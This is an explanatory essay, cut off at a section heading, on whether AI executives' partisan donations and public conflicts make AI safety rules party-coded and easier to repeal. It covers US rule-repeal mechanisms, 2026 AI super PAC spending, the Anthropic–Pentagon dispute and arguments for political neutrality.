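# Partisan AI company leaders and the survival of AI safety rules

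## What taking sides, polarization and fragility mean here

AI safety rules are laws, executive orders, agency rules and signed commitments that require or ask AI developers to test powerful models, disclose facts about them, report on them or limit them. They apply mainly to frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models. Leaders of the largest of these companies now give money to political parties, praise or attack presidents, and fund rival election campaigns. Some observers fear that this will tie safety rules to one party, and that rules tied to a party will be dropped sooner when the other party takes office. Others think that executives' politics hardly matter, or even help the rules survive.

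In a hypothetical case, the head of a frontier developer gives heavily to one party and campaigns for its bill requiring developers to report dangerous test results to the government. The bill becomes law, but two years later the party loses an election, and members of the new majority try to repeal the law, calling it a favor to a rich donor. The dispute is over whether the donor's politics caused this or the new majority would have tried anyway, because the law costs companies money or because new majorities go after much of what their predecessors passed. The reverse could also happen, with the executive disliking the law and joining the party that attacks it, and the other party defending it. In both versions the law becomes party-coded, meaning that people widely see it as belonging to one party.

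### A chain of four links

For an executive's politics to bring down a rule in this way, four things have to happen in turn.

1. A leader takes a side. This fails if the leader gives to both parties or changes sides whenever power does. It also weakens if leaders of rival companies line up behind different parties and blur the picture.
2. People attach the side to the rules. Voters may never hear of the donation, and those who do may connect it with taxes or military contracts and never with model testing.
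3. Voters or lawmakers split. People can know perfectly well which party an executive supports and go on wanting the same rule.
4. The rules fall when power changes hands. A majority that dislikes a rule may lack the votes or the time to repeal it, or may discover that its own supporters like it.

If each of the four steps had a 70 percent chance of following from the ones before it (an invented figure), the whole chain would hold about 24 percent of the time. But this calculation leaves out the direct influence of money and lobbying on lawmakers, who can split over a rule that the public has never noticed. Executives may also pick the party that already shares their view of regulation, in which case the parties divided first and the donations followed from that division. Finding both donations and party splits doesn't show which came first.

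### Partisan gaps and what they hide

The partisan gap is the basic measure of a split among voters. It is the share of one party's supporters who hold a view minus the share of the other party's supporters who do, in percentage points. Mass polarization is a widening of that gap. Elite polarization is a widening split between the parties' politicians, visible in votes, bills and platforms. A cross-cutting issue divides each party internally more than it divides the parties from each other. The invented figures below show different ways these patterns can combine.

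| Invented survey statement | Democrats who agree | Republicans who agree | Partisan gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers must test powerful models before release | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
| Government should regulate AI carefully | 74% | 71% | 3 points |
| A federal agency should write and enforce the rules | 68% | 33% | 35 points |
| Congress should pause the largest training runs | 52% | 48% | 4 points |

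If 85 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of Republicans supported mandatory testing, a headline could truthfully report a 25-point divide. Yet a Republican member of Congress who voted to repeal the testing rule would be opposing 60 percent of the party's own supporters. If the shares a year earlier had been 62 and 55 percent, the gap would have grown from 7 points to 25 while support rose in both parties. These figures don't measure how strongly people hold their views. The 40 percent of Republicans who disagree might care far more than the 60 percent, and so be more likely to vote in primaries.

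The gap on careful regulation is only 3 points, but voters disagree about who should do the regulating. Those who want care but distrust federal agencies could accept the repeal of an agency's rule without feeling that they had changed their minds. Pausing training runs is the cross-cutting case. Each party is split almost evenly on it, so a party leader who took a firm position would annoy nearly half of the party's supporters.

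Political scientists often use "mass polarization" more narrowly, for opinions that move toward the extremes, and distinguish it from sorting, in which views and party membership come to match. In an electorate split 50–50 on a rule, the partisan gap is zero if each party contains equal shares of supporters and opponents. If all the supporters then join one party and all the opponents join the other, the gap becomes 100 points, even though nobody has changed their opinion of the rule. Fiorina and Abrams (2008), in *Political Polarization in the American Public*, reviewed the US evidence and found clear sorting but little or no sign that citizens' policy positions had polarized over the previous two to three decades. A later analysis, *United & Divided*, found that both had increased among ordinary Americans, with increases in sorting two to nine times as large as increases in polarization.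 Sorting alone may be enough to endanger a rule, since politicians answer first to the voters in their own party.

It is less certain how divisions among politicians reach voters. One likely route is the party cue, which is information that a party or its leader supports or opposes something. Voters use these cues to form their own views. Few people will study the reporting thresholds for AI models, and knowing their party's position saves them the trouble. In 2008, Fiorina and Abrams saw no conclusive evidence that polarized elites had polarized voters. *From on High*, a British Journal of Political Science article summarized by PoliSciData, however, uses four decades of election surveys and measures of politicians' ideology to link the two. It finds that as party leaders moved apart, citizens got better at identifying the party closest to their views, which added to polarization among voters.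 A company head is not a party leader, so a donation becomes a party cue only if politicians or the press connect it with the party's position on an AI safety rule.

### Who can undo which rule

Even a rule that one party has come to hate may be hard to remove, and how hard depends on its legal form.

A statute is the hardest kind of safety rule to undo. Richards (2021) points out in *Executive Orders*, a primer for Congress, that only a later law can change one. A federal law needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so a new majority with 54 seats needs votes from its opponents. The main exception is budget reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority.

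Agency rules have legal force because Congress has delegated power to the agencies. To repeal a rule, an agency must generally repeat the procedure that created it, which means publishing a proposal, taking public comments, responding to the significant ones and issuing a final text. Bowers and Sheffner (2021), in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, add that the agency must give good reasons for the change, address earlier factual findings that conflict with it, and consider people who rely on the old rule. Courts apply the same scrutiny to a repeal as to a new rule, and they have usually required the full procedure for suspending a published rule too. An agency can normally withdraw guidance, which explains how it reads or will apply the law, without asking for comments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions*.

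These brakes have weakened. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes how agencies have stretched the legal exceptions to public comment, including one for "good cause" that courts have long treated as an emergency measure. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed part of its civil rights regulations without allowing comment before or after. The paper also cites a Union of Concerned Scientists count, which found that about 31 percent of the final rules issued between January 20 and July 31, 2025 had no notice and comment. Without a matching figure for earlier administrations, that number does not show how large the change is. Courts can still overturn rules, and one threw out much of a February 2026 rule on immigration appeals. But many of these repeals take effect at once, so companies may be free of the repealed rules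 for months before a judge decides.

Congress can act faster under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets both chambers overturn a recent agency rule by simple majority, with no filibuster and at most ten hours of Senate debate. The president must sign the resolution, or Congress must override a veto. The rule is then treated as though it had never taken effect, and the agency may not reissue it in substantially the same form unless a new law allows it. If Congress adjourns for the session within 60 working days of receiving a rule, the review period restarts in the next session, so a new Congress can overturn rules that an outgoing administration finished in its last months.

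The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* counts 43 rules overturned under the act up to October 2026: one in the Congress of 2001–2002, 16 in 2017–2018, three in 2021–2022 and 23 in 2025–2026. Each of those Congresses began in the month the presidency changed parties. The act's design partly explains this pattern, since presidents rarely sign resolutions overturning their own agencies' rules, and 43 is very few compared with the thousands of rules agencies issue every year. Still, an AI safety rule issued in an administration's final months faces a risk of being overturned that it would mostly avoid if it were finished two years earlier.

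Executive orders are easier to undo than either. A president can cancel a predecessor's order immediately by signing a new one, without consulting Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the standard example. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell workers that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009.

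Richards notes that Obama's order still stood in March 2021, after a full Republican presidency. Clinton replaced Ronald Reagan's order on how agencies weigh the costs and benefits of new rules, but kept many of its basic features. So although a president can revoke an order at will, a change of party does not always end it. Congress can make an order's terms last longer by writing them into statute, as it did with a set of sanctions on Russia. It can also nullify an order that rests on powers it delegated, but the president can veto the attempt, and one study that Richards cites found that Congress had modified fewer than 4 percent of orders.

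A voluntary commitment is a company's promise, often made at a government's request. Unless a contract or statute backs it, the company can drop it, and a new government can stop asking for it. This form is the most directly exposed to an executive's politics, because the same person who took a side also decides whether to keep the promise.

### Four ways for a rule to end

A rule's durability is how long it stays in force and is enforced, especially after power changes hands. Repeal is the most visible way for a rule to end, but there are others. Officials can leave it on the books and decline to enforce it. Legislators can deny it funding. Richards describes a legal unit that a 1943 order provided for, and Congress still prohibited funding for it in 2009. A higher level of government can also override the rule, which is called preemption in the United States.

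Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law override conflicting state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper, 2023) explains that Congress can preempt state law expressly, in the text of a statute, or by implication. An earlier version of that primer (2019) divides implied preemption into two kinds. Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves no room for state rules. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both laws at once, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do.

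This is a current threat for AI because states have passed laws where Congress has not. In mid-2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order that set up a task force to sue states and authorized agencies to withhold federal funds from them, according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026). The legal analysis *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) notes that the order does not itself preempt state laws.

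Preemption can also replace state safety rules with federal ones. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a House draft that would bar state laws on AI model development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Whether this would strengthen or weaken safety rules depends on how the federal duties compare with the state ones they displace.

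Within weeks, Colorado's AI Act was blocked in court, left unenforced and replaced. The 2024 law dealt mainly with automated decisions about people, not with the most powerful models. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* reports that the developer xAI sued, the US Justice Department joined on xAI's side, and a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state's attorney general confirmed he would not enforce the law that summer while its replacement was pending. On May 14 the governor signed a much narrower law, which CBS News (2026) described as having broad bipartisan support. The same Democratic senator, Robert Rodriguez, sponsored both laws (Wilson, 2026, *These tech regulation laws passed the Colorado Legislature this year*). Power had changed hands in Washington but not in Colorado, and the new administration's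 lawyers were in court against the law, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from party politics and how much from second thoughts.

### Why the United States is the main case

Most leading AI developers are American, and two parties dominate American politics, so a company head who sides with one is not siding with the other. Power also changes hands often enough to test whether rules survive a change of party. Democrats held the White House and both chambers of Congress in January 2021, and Republicans held all three four years later. Democrats won back Congress on November 3, 2026, with at least 54 Senate seats and an estimated 255 House seats, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026).

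That last change affects only some kinds of rules. Trump remains president until January 2029 and has promised to veto the Democrats' agenda, according to PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026). Neither party can therefore easily repeal a federal statute over the other's objections. The same administration still controls executive orders and agency rules, although the new Congress will have more say over the money to carry them out.

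## How AI company leaders have taken political sides

An executive's politics can make a safety rule look partisan only if the executive has visibly picked a party. Since 2024, the leaders of the largest AI companies have done several things that people call taking sides. Some have given their own money to a party's cause, and some have publicly praised or attacked Trump. Others fund super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them, and which often support both parties. Anthropic has fought the administration in court, while other leaders have sought favor with whoever holds office. A large gift to a president's super PAC is about as clear a sign of party support as an executive can give, but money for a committee that backs both parties is better evidence of a view on AI policy than of party loyalty.

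### Personal gifts to the Republican side

Elon Musk has gone furthest in taking political sides. He founded the AI developer xAI, which his rocket company SpaceX now owns. In 2024 he spent more than $250 million to help Trump and other Republicans, most of it through his own super PAC, America PAC. In early 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's drive to cut federal staff and spending. He left at the end of May, attacked Trump's budget bill within days, and announced a third party in July.

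He was back on the Republican side by the 2026 midterms. America PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on October 5, lists about $264,000 for the year on Republican David Valadao's House race and $354,000 on Republican Jay Feely's. A voter registration group with ties to America PAC also gave $1.5 million to a Republican super PAC, according to *‘Nonpolitical’ Voter Registration Group Gave $1.5 Million to GOP Super PAC* (Moore, 2026).

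Musk's position on safety rules has been hard to predict from his party. In August 2024, weeks after endorsing Trump, he endorsed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety measures. Less than two years later, his company xAI sued to stop Colorado's AI Act.

At OpenAI, the large gifts came from the company's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife Anna gave a combined $50 million to two political groups, as Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found in federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. About half went to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, and was clearly a partisan gift. The rest went to Leading the Future, an industry network that supports candidates from both parties. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million but pulled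 out, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

Tallies often count Brockman's money as OpenAI's because he is so senior. Citation Needed, which tracks the technology industry's political spending, counted $199 million in contributions from 18 AI-related companies by July 2026. It attributed 25 percent, or about $50 million, to OpenAI, so nearly all of that share seems to be the Brockmans' own money. It attributed 10 percent, or about $20 million, to Anthropic, which matches a donation the company itself had made by then.

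### Courting whoever governs

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given far less than Brockman, and has given to both Republicans and Democrats. In 2016 he called Trump a threat to the country. After the 2024 election he gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and in January 2025 he stood beside the new president at the White House to announce a data center project. Mission Local reports that he also gave $7,000 to Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who introduced a bill this year to regulate AI.

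Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has moved in a similar way. In 2020 he and his wife gave about $400 million to help election offices run the vote, and many Republicans attacked the grants as help for Democrats. Meta later gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and in January 2025 it ended its US fact-checking program, which conservatives had long disliked. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has publicly praised Trump and negotiated with him over chip sales to China. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from some of those sales. Huang's politics bear less directly on rules for testing models, because Nvidia sells chips to frontier developers and has dealt with Washington mainly over export controls.

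Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) describes the inaugural gifts as an investment that gained the donors influence over policy. The center campaigns for stricter limits on political money, and the timing of a gift and a favorable policy can't prove that the gift bought the policy. But the motive it describes fits these three men better than party loyalty does. Executives who pay to be on good terms with a Republican president could do the same with a Democratic one.

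### Two networks with an arm in each party

Much of the industry's election money has gone through two rival networks. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and wants a single federal framework that would preempt state AI laws, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Its biggest backers besides the Brockmans are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups active in AI politics, reports that they gave $25 million each. They are included here as funders because they run a venture capital firm rather than a frontier developer.

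Public First, which supports tighter regulation, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it $1 million in May 2026. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the network, in two equal donations in February and July 2026. The company stipulated that its money could not go toward elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). But the money could still cover the nonprofit's other costs, freeing money from other donors for campaigns.

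Each network has a committee for Democratic races and another for Republican ones. The spending figures below come from Citation Needed and run to early July 2026.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Spent for Democrats | $7.2 million | $15.6 million |
| Spent for Republicans | $9.3 million | $4.7 million |
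| Spent against Democrats | $8.0 million | $0 |
| Spent against Republicans | $0 | about $0.1 million |

One contest accounts for most of the pattern in the table, in which Leading the Future attacks only Democrats and Public First mostly helps them. Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's law on frontier developers, ran in the Democratic primary for a safe Democratic House seat in Manhattan, so the networks were fighting over which Democrat should hold it. They spent $21.3 million for or against him, by Sledge's count. About $13 million came from the Public First side, and Leading the Future spent at least $6 million to defeat him, according to Mission Local. Bores lost. Without that race, Public First would have spent more on Republicans than on Democrats up to July, and Leading the Future would have spent little against anyone.

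Leading the Future has also divided its funds evenly, sending $10 million to each of its two arms in the second quarter of 2026, as Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported. By October it had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans. The group tailors its ads to their audience. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior." Neither ad indicated which party favors safety rules.

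The newer groups that Gage calls AI populists are more partisan. Guardrails Alliance draws on tech workers and teachers' unions, and one of Tomorrow Together's two leaders worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. Gage says the groups aim to make Democrats the party that stands up to AI companies. In the general election they opposed nine Republicans and one Democrat. Shaunna Thomas, who directs Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that opposing the Trump administration on AI was an important place for Democrats to be "stepping into – boldly." The groups' effort is the most open attempt in the record to tie AI regulation to a party. It comes from employees, unions and campaign professionals, and no company head leads it.

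### What the 2026 campaign cost

AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by November 6, three days after the election. Gage puts $27.9 million of that on the industry side and $44.4 million on the safety and populist side. The figures come from a tracker run by the AI policy publication Transformer. *About This Tracker* says it follows a chosen list of committees and takes its data from filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees US campaign finance. The $72.3 million covers only independent expenditures, meaning money that groups spend for or against candidates without coordinating with a campaign. It excludes salaries, unspent cash and most work by affiliated nonprofits.

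That explains why much larger numbers circulate. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140 million by April. Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million in donations from companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated groups. Leading the Future's side had more to spend but was outspent in the races themselves because the group held back much of its money, ending the campaign with more than $20 million unspent.

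MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed on December 3, the deadline for the committees' post-election reports, shows that Trump's super PAC spent $471.2 million in 2026 up to November 23. This total includes money that the committee passed on and other costs, so it is not directly comparable with the $72.3 million. Still, the Brockmans' gift of about $25 million equals only around 5 percent of the total. The gift may matter more for showing which side OpenAI's president is on than for the funds it provided.

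Neither network is fully transparent. Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors, and the public knows about Anthropic's $40 million because Anthropic announced it. Leading the Future has a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors either. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Intercept.

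### Anthropic's conflict with the Trump administration

Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration were already poor when their main dispute began. Before the 2024 election, Amodei urged friends on Facebook to vote for Harris and likened Trump to a feudal warlord. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that would favor it over competitors. Amodei responded with a statement stressing how much Anthropic agreed with the administration's AI policy. The company was also working for the military under a $200 million Pentagon contract it signed in July 2025.

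The two sides then failed to agree on how the Pentagon could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that Claude would not power fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The label bars defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

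The administration said that Anthropic, a supplier, was trying to dictate what the military could lawfully do, and that depending on such a supplier was dangerous. Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security. Anthropic said the government was punishing it for publicly criticizing the Pentagon's views on AI. In a memo to staff that leaked in early March, Amodei wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump or flattered him, and that OpenAI's leaders had. He apologized for the memo's tone the same week.

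Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers, and the results so far conflict. In California, a federal judge temporarily blocked Trump's order and one of the designations in March. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that on August 27 the judge ruled that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation." The retaliation was for Anthropic's criticism of the administration's position during contract negotiations, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

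The government won the other case on September 25, when a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing security tasks the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defense work. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, and George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson.

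Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse expects this because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

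The contract talks concerned how one customer could use one product, not any safety rule. By September, the dispute had spread to regulation. Amodei published an essay calling for the leading AI companies to slow down together, and Trump rejected calls for more oversight, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026). Ten days later, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, reported a campaign by the president's allies to cast Amodei as the face of AI doom. A company head can therefore get a party label without giving a party anything, if the other side's leaders choose him as an opponent. That campaign is the closest thing in this record to a party cue about safety rules, because politicians themselves were making the connection.

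### Whom the companies' employees support

Critics also say that donors tied to Anthropic give almost only to Democrats. Filings largely support this for gifts made directly to candidates. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 gifts from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000. The two largest recipients, Bores and Scott Wiener, are both Democrats. Wiener, a California state senator, wrote the state's law on frontier developers. By the end of June, according to Mission Local, 45 employees had given Bores $254,000 and 34 had given Wiener about $200,000.

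That count covers people who name Anthropic as their employer and give a candidate more than $200 in total. It leaves out the company's $40 million and the larger sums that staff gave to super PACs. Five employees gave Public First a combined $2.2 million, on top of Amodei's $1 million. Public First describes itself as bipartisan, but the money mostly helped Democrats. In the second quarter of 2026, its lead committee raised about $3.4 million, much of it from Anthropic's executives and staff, and passed $3.3 million to its Democratic arm, according to Axios. At least one prominent donor, the researcher Jan Leike, also gave to the Republican arm. AnthroPAC, which Anthropic set up in April for voluntary staff donations, had raised about $119,000 by late May and was expected to give to both parties.

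This pattern of donations is weaker evidence of party loyalty than it looks, because someone who cared only about safety rules would have had good reason to give to Bores and Wiener. They wrote the two best-known state laws on frontier developers, and both were running for seats that a Democrat was almost certain to win.

Employees of rival companies gave in much the same way, though they gave less.

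| Employer | Direct gifts to candidates | To Bores | To Wiener | Larger gifts to outside groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | over $880,000 (to March 2026) | $254,000 | about $200,000 | $2.2 million to Public First; $790,000 to a pro-Bores committee |
| OpenAI | over $300,000 (to March 2026) | $86,000 | $93,000 | $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance; $200,000 to the same pro-Bores committee |
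| Google | about $274,000 (selected candidates, to June 2026) | $74,000 | $80,000 | $250,000 to Public First, from one engineer at Google DeepMind |

The OpenAI employees in these filings donated to Bores while Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president backs, was spending millions to defeat him. OpenAI says employees who donate speak for themselves and not for the company. Anthropic has said much the same about its staff.

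Transformer's *$274,451 in individual donations to AI-related political spending organizations* lists the recipients of donations from Google's employees, so the party split can be calculated exactly. Democrats received 93 percent of the money, and nearly all the rest went to Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska whom Public First also backed. The list covers only candidates the tracker follows, so the split among all donations by Google's employees could differ.

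Lopsided giving of this kind predates the dispute over AI rules. In an earlier midterm campaign, 15 percent of political donations by employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta went to Republicans. In *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right*, Pardes and Burke treated even that share as a shift toward conservatives.

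## The case that partisan executives put safety rules at risk

A company that builds a powerful AI model usually knows more about the model's dangers than outsiders do. Lawmakers who write safety rules have to rely partly on what the company tells them, and they have to guess at its motives. People who think partisan executives endanger safety rules worry mostly about how lawmakers will judge those motives. In their view, the rules are at risk if half the lawmakers stop believing the executives or stop wanting to do anything they ask for, even if the executives are honest and no matter which party they support.

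### How one company's roles undercut each other

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht makes the most careful version of the argument in *Anthropic Against Itself* (2025). Leicht assumes that Anthropic must keep building frontier models to matter at all, and says it also plays three other roles. As a neutral authority, it publishes data on what AI does in the world. As a policy advocate, it backs particular bills, including SB 53, Scott Wiener's California law on frontier developers. As a "political renegade," it keeps more distance from the Trump administration than its competitors do.

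Leicht cares most about the first role because of "warning shots", safety advocates' term for small harms or near misses that could move governments to act before a large harm occurs. For a cyberattack to serve as a warning, someone has to trace it to an AI model and explain how much worse it could have been. A developer has the usage records to do that, and its warnings should be credible because it has a commercial reason not to raise false alarms about its own product. These warnings will matter even more if companies keep their most capable models for internal use, where outsiders can't observe them.

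Policy advocacy weakens trust in what an AI company publishes about the dangers of its models. Opponents of a safety bill often disagree with its supporters about the facts, especially about how dangerous the models are. When the company that wants the bill also supplies the facts, opponents suspect it of publishing its most frightening findings and withholding the rest, so they discount what it publishes. The company then has a reason to release something more alarming to compensate. Leicht thinks critics exaggerated their suspicions of Anthropic, but he also thinks the truth makes little difference because the perception is hard to dispel and easy for adversaries to use.

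An example with invented numbers shows how large the discount could be. Suppose a senator sees a 20 percent chance that a new model could help someone build a weapon, and the developer then announces that it could. If the senator believes the developer would give this warning 90 percent of the time when the danger is real and 10 percent of the time when it isn't, the announcement should raise the senator's estimate to about 69 percent. If the senator thinks a campaigning company would give the warning 60 percent of the time when the danger isn't real, rather than 10 percent, the same announcement, based on the same test result, raises the estimate only to about 27 percent.

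A company's other choices also weaken its advocacy. An AI developer's support for a bill is useful because it suggests that the industry can accept the rule, but a company that goes too far beyond its competitors no longer represents the industry. If it is also distant from the administration, opponents can dismiss its proposals as partisan overreach, and its research is tainted by association with a party.

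In December 2025, Leicht concluded that Anthropic should cut back on politics and focus on providing trusted information, which only it can do well. He also advised against letting a single lab dominate any group's campaign funding, and said he wouldn't be surprised to see Anthropic money go to Public First. The company made its first donation two months later, and by September Trump's allies were campaigning against its chief executive. That sequence fits the argument, but the Pentagon dispute happened in between and could explain the hostility on its own.

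The essay doesn't measure how much anyone discounts Anthropic's findings. Leicht suspects that SB 53 would have passed without Anthropic, and expects future AI laws to pass through one side defeating the other more than through compromise. If so, a more neutral Anthropic might preserve the credibility of its evidence, but safety laws would still be associated with whichever side won.

### Quiet issues and loud ones

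A broader argument, which has circulated among AI safety advocates, draws on *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. In their theory of punctuated equilibrium, small circles of agencies, committees and interest groups handle most issues most of the time, treating them as technical matters and adjusting policy in small steps. Occasionally a crisis, a social movement or a change in how the press presents an issue pulls it into general politics, and policy can then change a great deal at once.

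Applied to AI, the theory suggests that safety rules are most likely to survive while few people fight about them. Once they become a partisan issue, one party could adopt opposition to them as part of its ideology, and a single election could undo years of work. An executive who picks a party helps take the issue away from specialists.

Advocates of this view cite gun control as a warning. For decades, policymakers and experts discussed it mainly as crime prevention. Then in 1977, at a convention in Cincinnati, members of the National Rifle Association shifted the organization's focus from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms. State gun laws later diverged, and some states let people carry guns without a permit while others let courts take guns from people they consider dangerous.

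The gun policy example supports the claim that party conflict brings larger and more opposed changes, but it is weaker evidence that existing rules are lost. The 1993 federal law requiring background checks on buyers at licensed dealers has outlasted several changes of party. The 1994 ban on certain semiautomatic weapons did lapse, but Congress had limited it to ten years, so opponents needed only to let it expire. Supporters of both parties still favor some restrictions, such as keeping guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders. The group that politicized the issue was also a membership organization backed by voters, and no AI executive has that kind of support.

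Protection of the ozone layer is the hopeful example. It shows that an issue can attract wide public attention without dividing the parties, at least when the evidence is strong and the main companies can afford the rule. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 was the kind of dramatic event that Baumgartner and Jones expect to break up a closed circle of specialists, and policy did change fast. Evidence of damage was clear and immediate, and industry helped to work out a solution, although DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted limits for years before supporting them in 1986, when substitutes were in prospect. In 1988 the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting the chemicals responsible, without a dissenting vote.

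Public attention is separate from party conflict, and the argument for neutrality depends only on party conflict being dangerous. Attention may even calm people. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested competing political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation in several countries. The messages moved people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but made them less willing to take political action and less likely to support extreme petitions. These messages were about jobs and incomes, so the result may not apply to rules on testing models.

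Keeping an issue among specialists also has drawbacks. After a violent attack that AI safety groups condemned, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* attributed part of the problem to a technical community that had warned of the danger before building a broad coalition, which left frightened people with few ordinary political outlets for their anger.

### No second cause

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, offers the most practical advice. It opens with an imaginary astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2035, but spends her spare time posting about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be right, but listeners wonder how real the asteroid can be and begin to see it as one more of her political causes.

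The post accepts that the movement must engage in politics, because its members want governments to license models and sign treaties. It distinguishes this from "hobby politics," such as opinions on immigration or the Middle East. It proposes that safety organizations endorse nobody except perhaps over AI safety, that their most public figures keep other causes to themselves, and that the organizations cultivate champions in both parties. It includes the last proposal because climate change became a party issue despite a universal message, once industries with money at stake worked to make it one.

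These rules for activists can also be applied to executives. Anthropic's gifts to Public First might pass, since that network exists to promote AI regulation. Dario Amodei's plea to friends to vote for Kamala Harris would not, and neither would Elon Musk's spending for Trump, because each also meant supporting a party's positions on other issues. Leicht would also worry about the Public First money. The two arguments therefore differ on whether an executive can campaign hard for safety rules alone without damaging those rules.

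Readers of the LessWrong post raised other doubts. One pointed out that nearly half the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favor climate action, so climate may be a poor model of how issues divide. Another thought that avoiding the left had already done harm, because safety-minded people didn't learn its suspicion of commercial motives, which might have kept them out of AI companies. *Politics is an EA blindspot* makes a related complaint about the effective altruism movement, from which AI safety draws many supporters. It argues that people who avoid political topics in public end up with a poor understanding of the US government, whose decisions matter most.

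### The charge that the rules serve their sponsor

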